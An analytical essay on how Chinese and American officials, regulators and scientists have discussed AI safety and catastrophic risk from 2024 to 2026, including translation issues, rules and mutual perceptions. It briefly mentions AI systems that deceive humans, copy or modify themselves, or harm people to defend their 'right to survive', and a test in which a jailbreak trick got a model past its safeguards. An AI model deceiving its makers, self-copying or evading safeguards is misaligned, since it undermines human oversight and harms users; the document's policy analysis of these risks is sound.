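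China's official guidelines on AI risk use the word *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes from TC260, a national standards committee with "Cybersecurity" in its English name. In Chinese, the document's title and the committee's name both contain *anquan*. The first sentence of the section on principles uses the word in a diplomatic slogan about common and cooperative security, then for whatever China must balance against development, and then for the risks of AI itself. In Xinhua's English report of Guo's second answer, China gives equal weight to development and "security" and wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Guo almost certainly said *anquan* both times.

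Chinese law requires a "safety assessment" before a chatbot's release, but most of that assessment is about politically sensitive answers. A hopeful reader may wrongly assume that someone tests whether the system deceives its makers. A "security" standard from a cybersecurity committee includes lines about loss of control, which a suspicious reader may miss by assuming that the standard covers only censorship and hacking.

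Chinese insiders also have to guess what the leadership means by AI *anquan* (safety or security). In July 2024, the Party leadership's Third Plenum set the goal of an *anquan* supervision system for AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how officials explained this goal. The plenum's decision listed it alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a provincial official writing in the *People's Daily* took the goal to include research on frontier safety technology and the control of large general-purpose models.

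Translation from English to Chinese can cause the same confusion. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, many people in London and Washington saw a change of priorities. A Chinese translator who used the ordinary word for both "safety" and "security" would have given the institute the same name before and after.

No translation fixes this, but a reader can look past the label to the hazard that a rule asks companies to test for.

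### Rules about speech and rules about control

China's detailed AI rules mainly address information risks. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, and in 2023 it required companies to assess their generative AI systems before offering them to the public. Companies must also register these services with the authorities. Singer and colleagues write that the immediate priority was "content security", which means keeping AI output within the limits the Party sets for public discussion. The government loosened even these controls slightly to support growth. The final version of the 2023 regulation was less strict than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*.

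The committee's 2024 requirements for generative AI, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), are more specific about speech than about loss of control. If a user enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company must suspend service to that user. The requirements also call for caution with any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. This instruction addresses loss of control, which is remarkable in a national technical document, but it sets no numerical threshold or penalty.

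The 2026 framework goes further on loss of control. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control, and an appendix covers the management of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, guided the committee, which drew on research institutes and companies. The regulator's involvement gives the text more standing than a professor's essay. However, Guo described the contents as recommendations, and the drafters call innovation the "first task".

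The testing China requires before release is stronger than any American requirement, but roughly equal to what leading American companies do anyway, according to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The requirement covers consumer products. The 2023 regulation doesn't cover a system that a laboratory builds and uses only internally, and a system that speeds up its own development might first become dangerous during such internal use.

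China's rules about speech have still given the state tools that are useful for dealing with misalignment. The government can already keep an untested chatbot off the market, and it has organizations that run the tests. Adding a test for deception or self-copying would require an order from senior officials and some technical work, but not a new kind of law.

### The association that faces outward

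The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It represents China abroad, and Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews and read hundreds of Chinese documents, found few signs that it would also run such tests at home.

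The association is a coalition of existing institutions, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. One surprising member is an industrial development center under the industry ministry that had little previous connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest the center may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests against those of the safety experts.

Some members, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI, have run their own evaluations of models. Some of these test for answers that harm China's image, and others test whether a model will help make chemical weapons. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

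They conclude that the government's support probably comes mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions. But they also note that Beijing accepted an institution concerned with catastrophic risk while France and India were setting up institutes that hardly mentioned it. If China had only wanted to take part, it could have set up an institute like theirs.

### What the scientists say

Chinese scientists have spoken far more bluntly than any leader. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said of humanity, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." That year, Yao, the prominent AI researchers Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, and several Western colleagues also signed a statement that unsafe AI might pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes.

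Wasil and Durgin collected many Chinese statements about catastrophic AI risk. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked why a superintelligence should treat humans better than humans treat ants. In 2020 Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, warned of machines that would harm people to defend their own "right to survive". As his example shows, the same person can care about both controlling information and preventing runaway AI, although the two concerns lead to different rules.

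The collection can't show how common these views are. Wasil and Durgin searched for terms like "existential risk" and "alignment", picked statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and favored senior people. They say openly that they weren't trying to describe the debate over whether the risks are real. The same method would find plenty of worried people in almost any country with a large AI industry. What it does rule out is the idea that nobody in China talks about the subject. (Surveys, including one of Chinese students, are the better tool for finding out how many people worry.)

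*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three men over many years, which makes it easier to judge how deep their worry goes. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that would surpass humans. He was hopeful but admitted that people might meet devils instead of angels. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on defenses against dangerous AGI, and in 2023 he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. Later he said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Evidently, a Chinese scientist can take the risk of catastrophe seriously without wanting to slow AI development.

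Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the topic later but has put more resources into it. He argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. The laboratory presents its model SafeWork-R1 as safe by design, but the model's basic training doesn't obviously differ from that of other advanced models.

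Vocabulary also makes it hard to interpret Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, who has talked about losing control in two senses. In 2022 he said that humans had "already lost control" of machines that were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably and that criminals were using deepfakes, not that machines were escaping their makers. But he has also said that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Someone searching Chinese texts for "loss of control" would count both remarks as the same worry.

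In June 2026 the American journalist Will Knight reported for *WIRED* from an AI conference in Beijing under the headline *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*. The program included sessions on recursive self-improvement, the idea that models can rewrite their own code and keep getting better. The idea behind many catastrophe scenarios was therefore an ordinary topic at a large Chinese conference three months before the committee put it in its preface. The sessions don't prove that participants feared recursive self-improvement, since some researchers look forward to it.

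### Who the words are for

Most of the sources that Huang, Zhou and Zhang use are Chinese-language speeches and articles on Chinese platforms. Many come from events with entirely Chinese audiences and no publicity in English, so the concern expressed in them is unlikely to be a performance for foreigners.

Yao's Shanghai speech is weaker evidence of concern, because the conference was international and China used it to display its role in AI governance. The 2026 framework falls in between, because officials released it at the opening of a domestic cybersecurity week but attached a complete English translation. Among the leaders' statements, Xi's remarks to the Politburo are the strongest evidence, followed by the Third Plenum decision, which sets priorities for Chinese officials. Xi's remarks to Trump and Ding's at Davos are the weakest.

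A statement can pass the test and still be insincere, because people have motives at home too. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells safeguards for AI. A laboratory director who talks about risk may want a grant, and a professor may want to look like part of a global class of farsighted scientists. According to the survey of the three men, that last motive is plausible when someone's interest in risk is recent and shallow.

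Limits on speech also make it harder to tell what Chinese experts believe. They have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. In 2015, and even in 2020, there was no official slogan about human control that they had to echo by expressing worry about superintelligence, so Huang's and Fang's early writings probably reflect what they thought. Now that Xi has used the phrase internationally, a scientist who uses it may only be repeating the official position. Official approval therefore makes expressions of concern more common but each one less informative. A scientist who agreed with Amodei in September 2026 would also have had good reason to keep quiet after the foreign ministry spoke.

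Unequal translation may cause some of the misunderstanding. Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, observes that Chinese media quickly translate interviews with people like Altman and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, while English speakers seldom read these figures' Chinese counterparts. Chinese readers can therefore easily learn that prominent Americans fear AI, but Americans have to search for similar statements from China, and many will take not having seen any as evidence that none exist.

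### The case for doubt

American politicians have made heavy use of the claim that China ignores AI safety, but the case for it doesn't depend on them.

The Chinese state regulates AI in detail when it cares about an issue. Its rules specify how many forbidden questions a user can ask before the company must cut that user off. But Singer and colleagues found in mid-2025 that China had no binding requirements for frontier safety and no rigorous official testing of its most advanced models, and the 2026 framework offers only recommendations. A government that can regulate AI in such detail has presumably chosen not to do so for frontier safety.

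The released models also have weak safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8 percent. EFE reports that Chinese companies have continued to compete through open models, low prices and fast deployment. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards, and the company can't recall the model.

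China also appears to do little research on AI safety. The Beijing Academy of AI has produced little safety work despite its chairman's warnings. A reader commenting on the survey of the three scientists searched a public map of research and found only eight clusters of AI safety papers in which China's share exceeded 10%. Most of these clusters dealt with older topics such as backdoors and explainability. The count was quick and may have missed recent work. On this view, talking about safety is an easy way for China to look responsible, win support at the United Nations and criticize American companies.

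Parts of this case are weaker than they look. The DeepSeek figures are more than a year old and come from a rival government. They measure whether a person can get the model to do harm, not whether the model would escape control. Like China, the US federal government had no binding rules on frontier risk in 2025. Singer and colleagues also suggest that strict rules could make Chinese developers less competitive, but a country that was behind in AI would have that concern even if it feared catastrophe.

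The missing tests are harder to reconcile with serious concern. China has only a few frontier laboratories, several organizations able to test their models, and a registration system that could make testing compulsory. Testing for deception or self-copying would barely slow the laboratories down, so if the government didn't ask for it, the simplest explanation is low concern. Officials may also expect the danger to appear first in more advanced American systems, which would give them time to wait, but that would still mean they weren't very worried about their own laboratories in 2025.

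Sceptics have weaker grounds for claiming that China is racing recklessly toward AGI than for claiming that its rules are weak. The host of *The Cognitive Revolution* points out that China declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration made them available, which is odd for a country that puts AGI above everything else. But the refusal is also consistent with a plan to build up China's own chip industry, and it doesn't show whether Chinese leaders fear catastrophe.

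### From the scientists to the leaders

Academics are one of the main ways that policy ideas reach officials in China, and several of the scientists concerned about AI catastrophe are well placed to pass that concern on. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. Xue Lan, who signed the article "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" in *Science*, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who wrote in support of the new association, runs a security center at Tsinghua.

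Xi now uses some of their language. In 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired called for AI to always remain under human control in its published ethical norms, and by 2026 Xi was saying this to Trump. Singer and colleagues thought that a speech Xi had given by mid-2025 might already reflect the influence of Yao, Xue and their colleagues. But officials may have adopted the phrase because it is useful. It commits China to nothing specific, sounds responsible abroad, and serves the defense ministry's campaign about weapons as well as Yao's aims.

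Outsiders can be fairly confident that some senior Chinese scientists really fear catastrophe, because they said so early, in Chinese, and sometimes in stronger terms than any official line required. Outsiders know much less about Xi's views. He has approved discussion of the subject, let the regulator's committee write about self-improving AI, and raised human control with an American president. None of this shows how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, or what he would give up to avoid one.

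## What American officials have said about AI safety since 2025, and how China read it

American officials talk about AI often and in their own names, so a Chinese analyst who wants to know how worried Washington is can compare their speeches with what their departments do. The speeches and actions have not matched well, and in 2026 the speeches also became inconsistent with one another.

### What officials said in 2025, and what the government did

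Vice President JD Vance set the tone at the Paris AI summit on February 11, 2025. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit and that he would talk about AI opportunity instead. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the future of AI is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance said it would be won by those who build power plants and chip factories.

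Vance attributed the dangers he saw in AI to foreign governments. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, according to The American Bazaar. He also warned against coordinating with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI, Stancy (2025) reported for Fox News in *'Deregulatory flavor'*.

In Paris, more than 60 nations signed a joint statement on AI, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). The signatories promised, among other things, to make AI more accessible, so the refusal is weak evidence of how likely Washington thought a catastrophe was. Trump had taken a more relevant step on his first day in office, when he rescinded President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI. But the administration's stated objection was that the order would lead to heavy regulation, and officials could object to that without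 thinking AI harmless.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Carvao (2025) wrote the next day that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised that standards would no longer limit innovators but also said the center would uphold national security standards.

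Under the announcement, CAISI would keep doing much of a safety institute's work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their systems for risks the department called "demonstrable," such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The department did not list loss of control as an example, and it mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems only in connection with systems made by adversaries.

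Chinese readers were likely to notice that the new name dropped "safety". Britain's change from "safety" to "security" might not show in Chinese, because *anquan* can mean either, but Chinese has separate words for "standards" and "innovation".

The White House published the administration's main policy statement, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in July. It has "Winning the Race" above its title and opens with a quotation from Trump about "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." Three officials signed the introduction, which says America must win this race as it won the space race: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser. The section on diplomacy has headings about countering Chinese influence in international bodies and closing gaps in chip export controls.

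After the introduction, however, the White House admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain why a model produced a given output. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), systems for controlling AI, and resistance to deliberate attack. It also wants universities and agencies to look for weaknesses in AI systems together, and wants agencies to meet at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods.

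The White House's stated reason for this research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Someone afraid of misalignment would want to fund much of the same research, but a general who had never heard of misalignment could also want interpretable AI, simply because he needs reliable equipment. The plan is therefore weak evidence that its signatories feared losing control of AI. It is somewhat better evidence about how safe American systems might become, since the research would help against misalignment whatever the motive, though the plan only recommends the research, which could go unfunded.

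The plan also mixes political tests with safety tests, as Chinese rules do. It asks CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and would have the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias." This mixing could lead observers in either country to mistake the other's political tests for safety tests, or to overlook its safety tests.

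On September 24, 2025, Kratsios told a UN Security Council debate on AI that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, as Axios (2025) reported. According to a UN transcript, he also treated "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called existential risk" as dangers to progress.

Kratsios's phrase "so-called existential risk" is stronger evidence of a lack of concern than the refusal of UN control, though the refusal got more attention. A government could be terrified of superintelligence and still not trust the United Nations to manage it, but it would be much less likely to call the risk "so-called." Others at the meeting took the idea seriously. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio had briefed the Council, Britain's David Lammy had told it that superintelligence was on the horizon, and the Russian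 delegate, speaking after Kratsios, said that racing ahead without matching work on safety could pose an existential risk to humanity.

Like Vance, Kratsios worried about misuse, warning that improper use of AI could erode deterrence and strengthen systems of political control. Two months earlier, he had signed the plan for research on controlling AI. The speech and the plan are consistent if he thought that controlling AI was an engineering problem but that the idea of it causing extinction was a fantasy.

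### Mixed signals in 2026

Kratsios was still saying much the same in February 2026. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he told a summit in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control." He added that the administration had now said this many times.

Meanwhile the administration was becoming more willing to talk to China. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters piece in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

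We can't tell from that reason alone what Trump thinks of the danger, because a president who thought catastrophe fairly likely might still refuse new rules if he feared losing the lead more. But low concern is the better explanation given his other remarks. He has called catastrophic AI risk a hoax and said in November that it was less real than people claim.

On September 29, Trump and several leading AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, which limits what a rival can learn from it about American concern. A government that dismissed the danger could easily sign it, and the companies can stop complying when it harms their interests. Still, the accord is some evidence that Trump saw a danger to guard against.

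Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to expressing official concern. In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10, he said the dialogue with China was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in control of the technology. He also said nobody should have illusions about how much the two countries differed.

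Bessent's words deserve the same caution as Ding Xuexiang's at Davos, because he was speaking to people who favor better relations with China, a week before traveling there with Trump, and had good reason to sound cooperative. "Human judgment in command" is also as ambiguous as Xi's "human control," since it could refer to a superintelligence or to a missile. The proposal on testing is more specific. It resembles the exchange of safety practice that Sheehan had recommended in July, and carrying it out would require each side to reveal something about how it works.

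The new official vocabulary could also mislead readers. After the September summit, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The administration uses it for all AI, including existing systems, not only for systems far beyond human ability. Readers who hear that the administration has opened a dialogue on superintelligence may conclude that it has started to worry about machines escaping human control, when it may only be using a new name for AI.

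### The laboratories

People in the American AI industry were much more alarmed than the officials. A July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay that September both called for slower development at the frontier, and Altman and Musk sided with Amodei. Chinese readers could easily learn this because Chinese media quickly translate the views of prominent Americans.

It is less clear how Chinese officials should have interpreted these warnings. The people who know the systems best were frightened, which is a reason to take the danger seriously, but they were still building the systems, which casts doubt on how frightened they were. Amodei's terms on chips and the American lead made the warnings harder to judge, because a Chinese official heard one of the clearest American warnings about AI together with a proposal to keep China behind.

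An official in Beijing could reasonably discount the laboratories' fears when predicting American policy, because the laboratories wanted help from a government whose president was reluctant to add guardrails. Their fears were evidence of what some Americans believe, but did little to show whether the United States would slow down.

### Three conclusions a Chinese reader could draw

A Chinese reader could explain this record in at least three ways, and each would lead to a different response when Americans propose cooperation on safety:

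| Conclusion about the Americans | What the reader expects them to do | How an American safety proposal looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They dismiss the danger | Race whatever China does | Surprising, and perhaps insincere |
| They are worried but hide it to gain an edge | Take precautions quietly while telling others not to worry | Incomplete, with the best methods held back |
| They use talk of danger to hold China back | Justify more chip controls on grounds of safety | A trap |

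The last conclusion, that Americans invoke the danger as a weapon, does the most damage to cooperation, because more American warnings will only confirm it for a Chinese official who believes it. An official who thinks that Americans dismiss the danger could still change his mind if he saw evidence that they fear it.

### What Chinese officials and analysts wrote

Some Chinese statements can be mistaken for replies to American ones. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister of foreign affairs, spoke about AI safety in Paris on February 10, 2025, the day before Vance, so her remarks can't be a response to his speech, though they contrast strikingly with it. According to an English summary in Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she said that AI safety governance should rise above geopolitical interference. In the Chinese version, Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*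 (2025), she also explained that China had created a network for AI safety instead of a single institute because many ministries, research bodies and companies were already working on the subject, and a network let all of them take part.

Ma Zhaoxu, the Chinese vice-minister who spoke at the Security Council just before Kratsios, asked that AI remain under human control and warned that an arms race or misuse could lead to disasters. His explicit example of lost control was weapons that fire without human intervention, so he didn't clearly express fear of a misaligned system. Unlike Kratsios, however, he didn't deny the danger.

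In September 2025, Ma told the Council to reject decoupling, supply chain cutoffs and "high fences around a small yard," and not to stretch the concept of national security too far. The fence-and-yard phrase comes from the Biden administration's description of its own technology controls. Ma, a senior Chinese diplomat, was already treating American talk of security as an excuse for containment, but he was objecting to the chip controls, not to warnings about runaway AI, which the Trump administration wasn't giving.

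Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security center, CISS, drew a milder conclusion. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), she argued on May 14, 2026, just before Trump's talks in Beijing, that Washington had moved from governing innovation toward strategic competition, and that talk of winning the race now dominated many American policy discussions. Xiao, who takes part in meetings with American experts, also reported that many experts on both sides had similar concerns about where AI was heading, whatever their politics.

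Xiao complains that a government that sees every advance as one side's gain and the other's loss finds it politically difficult to cooperate on safety. Her criticism is about how much weight Washington gives the danger, not how likely it thinks the danger is. She also suggests that treating China only as a rival helps build agreement in American domestic politics. She therefore explains American behavior partly by the pressures on politicians, whereas the Cold War research found that people usually explain a rival's behavior by its character.

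In her undated essay *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao describes how the containment reading could spread. She argues that talk of a race encourages policymakers to see even defensive or precautionary measures as strategic moves. On this account, an American who restricted chip sales out of real fear of an AI catastrophe would look the same as one who restricted them to win the race.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays that CISS published in June, shows how much Chinese experts differ. One author, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the center, is fairly hopeful about Washington. He writes that after Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI, and he infers that both Democrats and Republicans recognize the need to engage with China on the subject.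 His evidence doesn't fully support this. It is easy to promise cooperation after a summit, and earlier that year Vance had warned against working with adversaries on AI. Even if Sun is right, Americans could be willing to talk about AI without fearing a catastrophe.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai read the Action Plan as part of a package meant to secure breakthroughs in advanced models and keep a technological lead through infrastructure and export controls. He does not mention its recommendations on interpretability or control, which the plan itself emphasizes less. Those recommendations would have been the most useful part of the plan for judging how safe American systems might become.

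Lu also gives the American government too much credit by listing "safety regulation" among the main things it does about AGI, alongside planning and paying for basic research. The federal government had no binding rules on frontier risk in 2025, and CAISI's agreements with developers were voluntary. Someone who relied on Lu would think Washington was more devoted to speed than its plan suggests and more active in regulation than it was.

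Qi Haotian credits the Americans with some restraint on military AI. He cites a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and writes that American military leaders have tried to signal that they don't want an uncontrolled arms race. He doesn't think these signals resolve much, because neither country is willing to look weak. He also considers "security dilemma" too mild a name for the problem, because each country wants to use AI to shift the balance in its own favor. His argument is a Chinese version of the view that incentives drive the race whatever each side believes.

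These essays are weaker evidence of Chinese beliefs than their detail makes them seem. The contributors wrote for an English-language collection just after their government agreed to a dialogue with Washington, and Tsinghua's center had spent years holding such talks. They had good reason to describe Americans as people one could work with. They probably wrote what they wanted Americans to read, which may or may not be what they tell officials in Beijing.

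The harsher readings appeared in September 2026, in response to Amodei. *Legal Daily* defended Chinese AI, and *Global Times* made an accusation of monopoly. Both responses fit the containment reading much better than the idea that Americans don't care about the danger.

The commentators in *Global Times* suspected an American of using his concern about AI to keep an edge, which is the reverse of suspecting that Washington hides its concern to gain one. Neither Xiao, Sun nor Lu suggests that American officials are secretly more worried than they sound. A Chinese analyst could have argued that they are, because in 2025 the administration mocked fears about AI in speeches while recommending research on how to control it. The simpler explanation is that the officials wanted reliable systems.

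The Americans who voiced the most fear met the most distrust. Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives when he said he was afraid, while nobody accused Kratsios of using fear against China when he called existential risk a fixation. If that pattern is common, American warnings will do little to convince Beijing that Americans are worried, at least while they come with demands for chip controls.

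### Was "Washington dismisses the risk" a fair reading?

The view that American officials dismissed the risk was largely accurate for 2025, if "the risk" means losing control of AI. The White House's science adviser had told the Security Council that existential risk was an ideological fixation, and no senior official had publicly corrected him. American analysts understood him the same way, so a Chinese reader could reach this conclusion without any bias against the United States. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the speech as a sign that the administration was skeptical of existential, large-scale risks from AI.

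Chinese officials would have been mistaken to conclude from these statements that the US government dismissed every serious danger from AI, because it was preparing to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration also did not speak for the laboratories or the public. Although the people making chip policy in 2025 were unafraid, a Chinese official who thought the same of Americans in general would have been wrong about many of the people building the models.

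In 2025 a Chinese planner could predict that the United States would race, because the White House had announced it. He would have made the same forecast whether he thought American leaders didn't see the danger or saw it but feared losing more. Which explanation is right matters only for working out what might persuade the Americans to stop.

By late 2026, China's reading still fit Trump but no longer fit the whole government. Bessent was talking about shared risks and testing models before release, and his department doesn't usually say such things against the president's wishes. But much of the change was in officials' willingness to cooperate, which is easier to establish than a change in what they feared. A channel for reporting incidents is useful even to people who dismiss superintelligence and misaligned AI as science fiction. It could help keep governments from mistaking a malfunctioning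 AI system for a deliberate attack, a danger Xiao had warned about in May.

A Chinese analyst who wrote in November 2026 that Washington would not work with China on AI safety was therefore out of date. There was still good evidence, much of it in Trump's own words, that he did not believe in AI catastrophe. An analyst could easily confuse that disbelief with a refusal to cooperate, and would then miss an opportunity that Xiao had been asking for. She had proposed communication about major incidents and discussions of safety testing, and six months later both were on Bessent's list.

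### Did any of this change what China did?

There is no public evidence that American indifference to AI safety led China to move faster. Such evidence might be a Chinese planning document that gives this indifference as a reason for speed, or an official's account of a decision made because of it. Xiao argues in general terms that talk of a race makes policymakers misread each other, but neither she nor Sun and Lu name a Chinese decision that resulted.

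The timing of Chinese policy doesn't show that Beijing acted because it thought Washington had abandoned safety. In July 2025, the month of the American Action Plan, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI. But Xi had already put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, while Biden was president and American officials often talked about safety. Trump's officials may have made China's campaign more attractive to other countries without causing it.

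Official language about AI risk became more dismissive in America but not in China. Xi called for early warning systems two months after Vance spoke in Paris, and by 2026 a government standards committee was writing about AI that improves itself. If Chinese officials had decided that caution was pointless because the Americans had none, they might have said less about these risks. But public statements are easy to make, and China could have been talking more about risk while telling its laboratories to hurry.

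Lu's account leaves little room for American speeches to have shaped Chinese policy. He thinks all policy since 2017 has developed around a national plan from that year, and he describes steady work on computing networks and industrial uses of AI. If he is right, Chinese officials would have done much the same after a gentler speech in Paris. Qi does describe a reaction to the United States, but he attributes it to military hardware. When one military deploys a new system, he argues, the other feels pressure and spends as much or more to catch up.

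American chip controls are more likely to influence Chinese policy than anything Vance or Kratsios said about safety, because they change what Chinese laboratories can build. The controls also make it hard to isolate how Chinese beliefs about American fears affect policy. A Chinese official who responds to new controls by pushing for domestic chips and faster models would do so whether he thought Washington was reckless, thought it was cautious and wanted to keep China weak, or had no opinion about American fears.

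## The claim in American politics that China ignores AI safety

Chinese commentators suspect that Americans use AI safety as an excuse to hold China back, while many American politicians and companies argue that China has no restraints on AI, so the United States can't have any either. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse (2025), who runs the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, paraphrases this American attitude as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" He thinks it pervades American policy and technology circles.

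People who reason this way often treat four claims as one: that China has no rules on AI, that it doesn't fear a catastrophe, that it is racing to superintelligence, and that it is about to overtake the United States. Any of these could be true without the others. Only the claim that China doesn't fear a catastrophe is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what China believes about the danger.

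### A test for threat inflation

Political scientists call it threat inflation when leaders make a danger sound worse than the evidence warrants. Thrall and Cramer, who edited a book on the subject, define it as an effort by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify."

Ordinary caution also means taking bad possibilities seriously, so the definition needs a way to tell the two apart. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offered one in a study of the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq. He counts a claim as inflation if it meets any of these conditions:

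- It goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- It belongs to a pattern of worst-case claims about matters that have little to do with one another.
- The speaker holds evidence for the worst case to a lower standard than evidence against it.
- The reasoning is circular. Bush officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions.

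Whether a speaker inflated a threat depends only on what the speaker claimed and what evidence the speaker had. One can also ask who gained and whether a correction followed. A speaker who stands to gain has a motive to exaggerate, though people gain from saying true things too. According to a chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, interest groups inflate threats because a few of them collect the benefits of an expansive foreign policy while the whole country shares the costs. AI safety laws create a similar imbalance, since they could cost a handful of companies a great deal.

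Public debate is working if false claims get corrected. That didn't happen before the Iraq war. Kaufmann blamed the president's control of intelligence, authority in foreign policy and power to reframe the question, along with a weak response from the press, experts and the opposition, and the shock of September 11. In *Selling the Market Short?*, Krebs and Kaufmann (2005) offered competing explanations of the failure. A president who talks about Chinese AI rules has less of an advantage than Bush had, because China publishes the rules.

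### Trump's remark to CBS

In an interview with Ross Douthat at the White House on November 6, 2026, Trump said that China had no guardrails. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) describes it as his first sit-down interview since the midterm elections. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* paraphrased him as saying that China had "no such restrictions". Trump spoke more loosely, saying that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want to put the United States in "a deep second position", and then that China had none.

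Douthat objected that China had the guardrail of a totalitarian state. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) also attributes to Douthat the line that "whatever Xi says goes" there, while Lautier attributes it to Trump. Trump had made the same point in September, when he told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. He evidently knew that the Chinese state could stop a company.

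Taken literally, the remark was false, because China has required companies to assess chatbots before release since 2023. The narrower claim that China had no binding rules against catastrophic risk would have been easier to defend, but the US federal government had none in 2025 either, so the lack of such rules gave China no advantage over the United States.

Trump also used a double standard, which is one of Kaufmann's signs of inflation. When *Time* magazine asked him about guardrails at home in late September, he pointed to the Justice Department and the FBI and said, "That's your guardrail over here." China also has police and prosecutors, as well as a regulator that can keep a chatbot off the market. In the same interview, Trump gave another reason to leave the industry alone, which doesn't depend on what China does: "We're making a lot of money with that industry" (Anews, *Trump cites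 Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks*, 2026).

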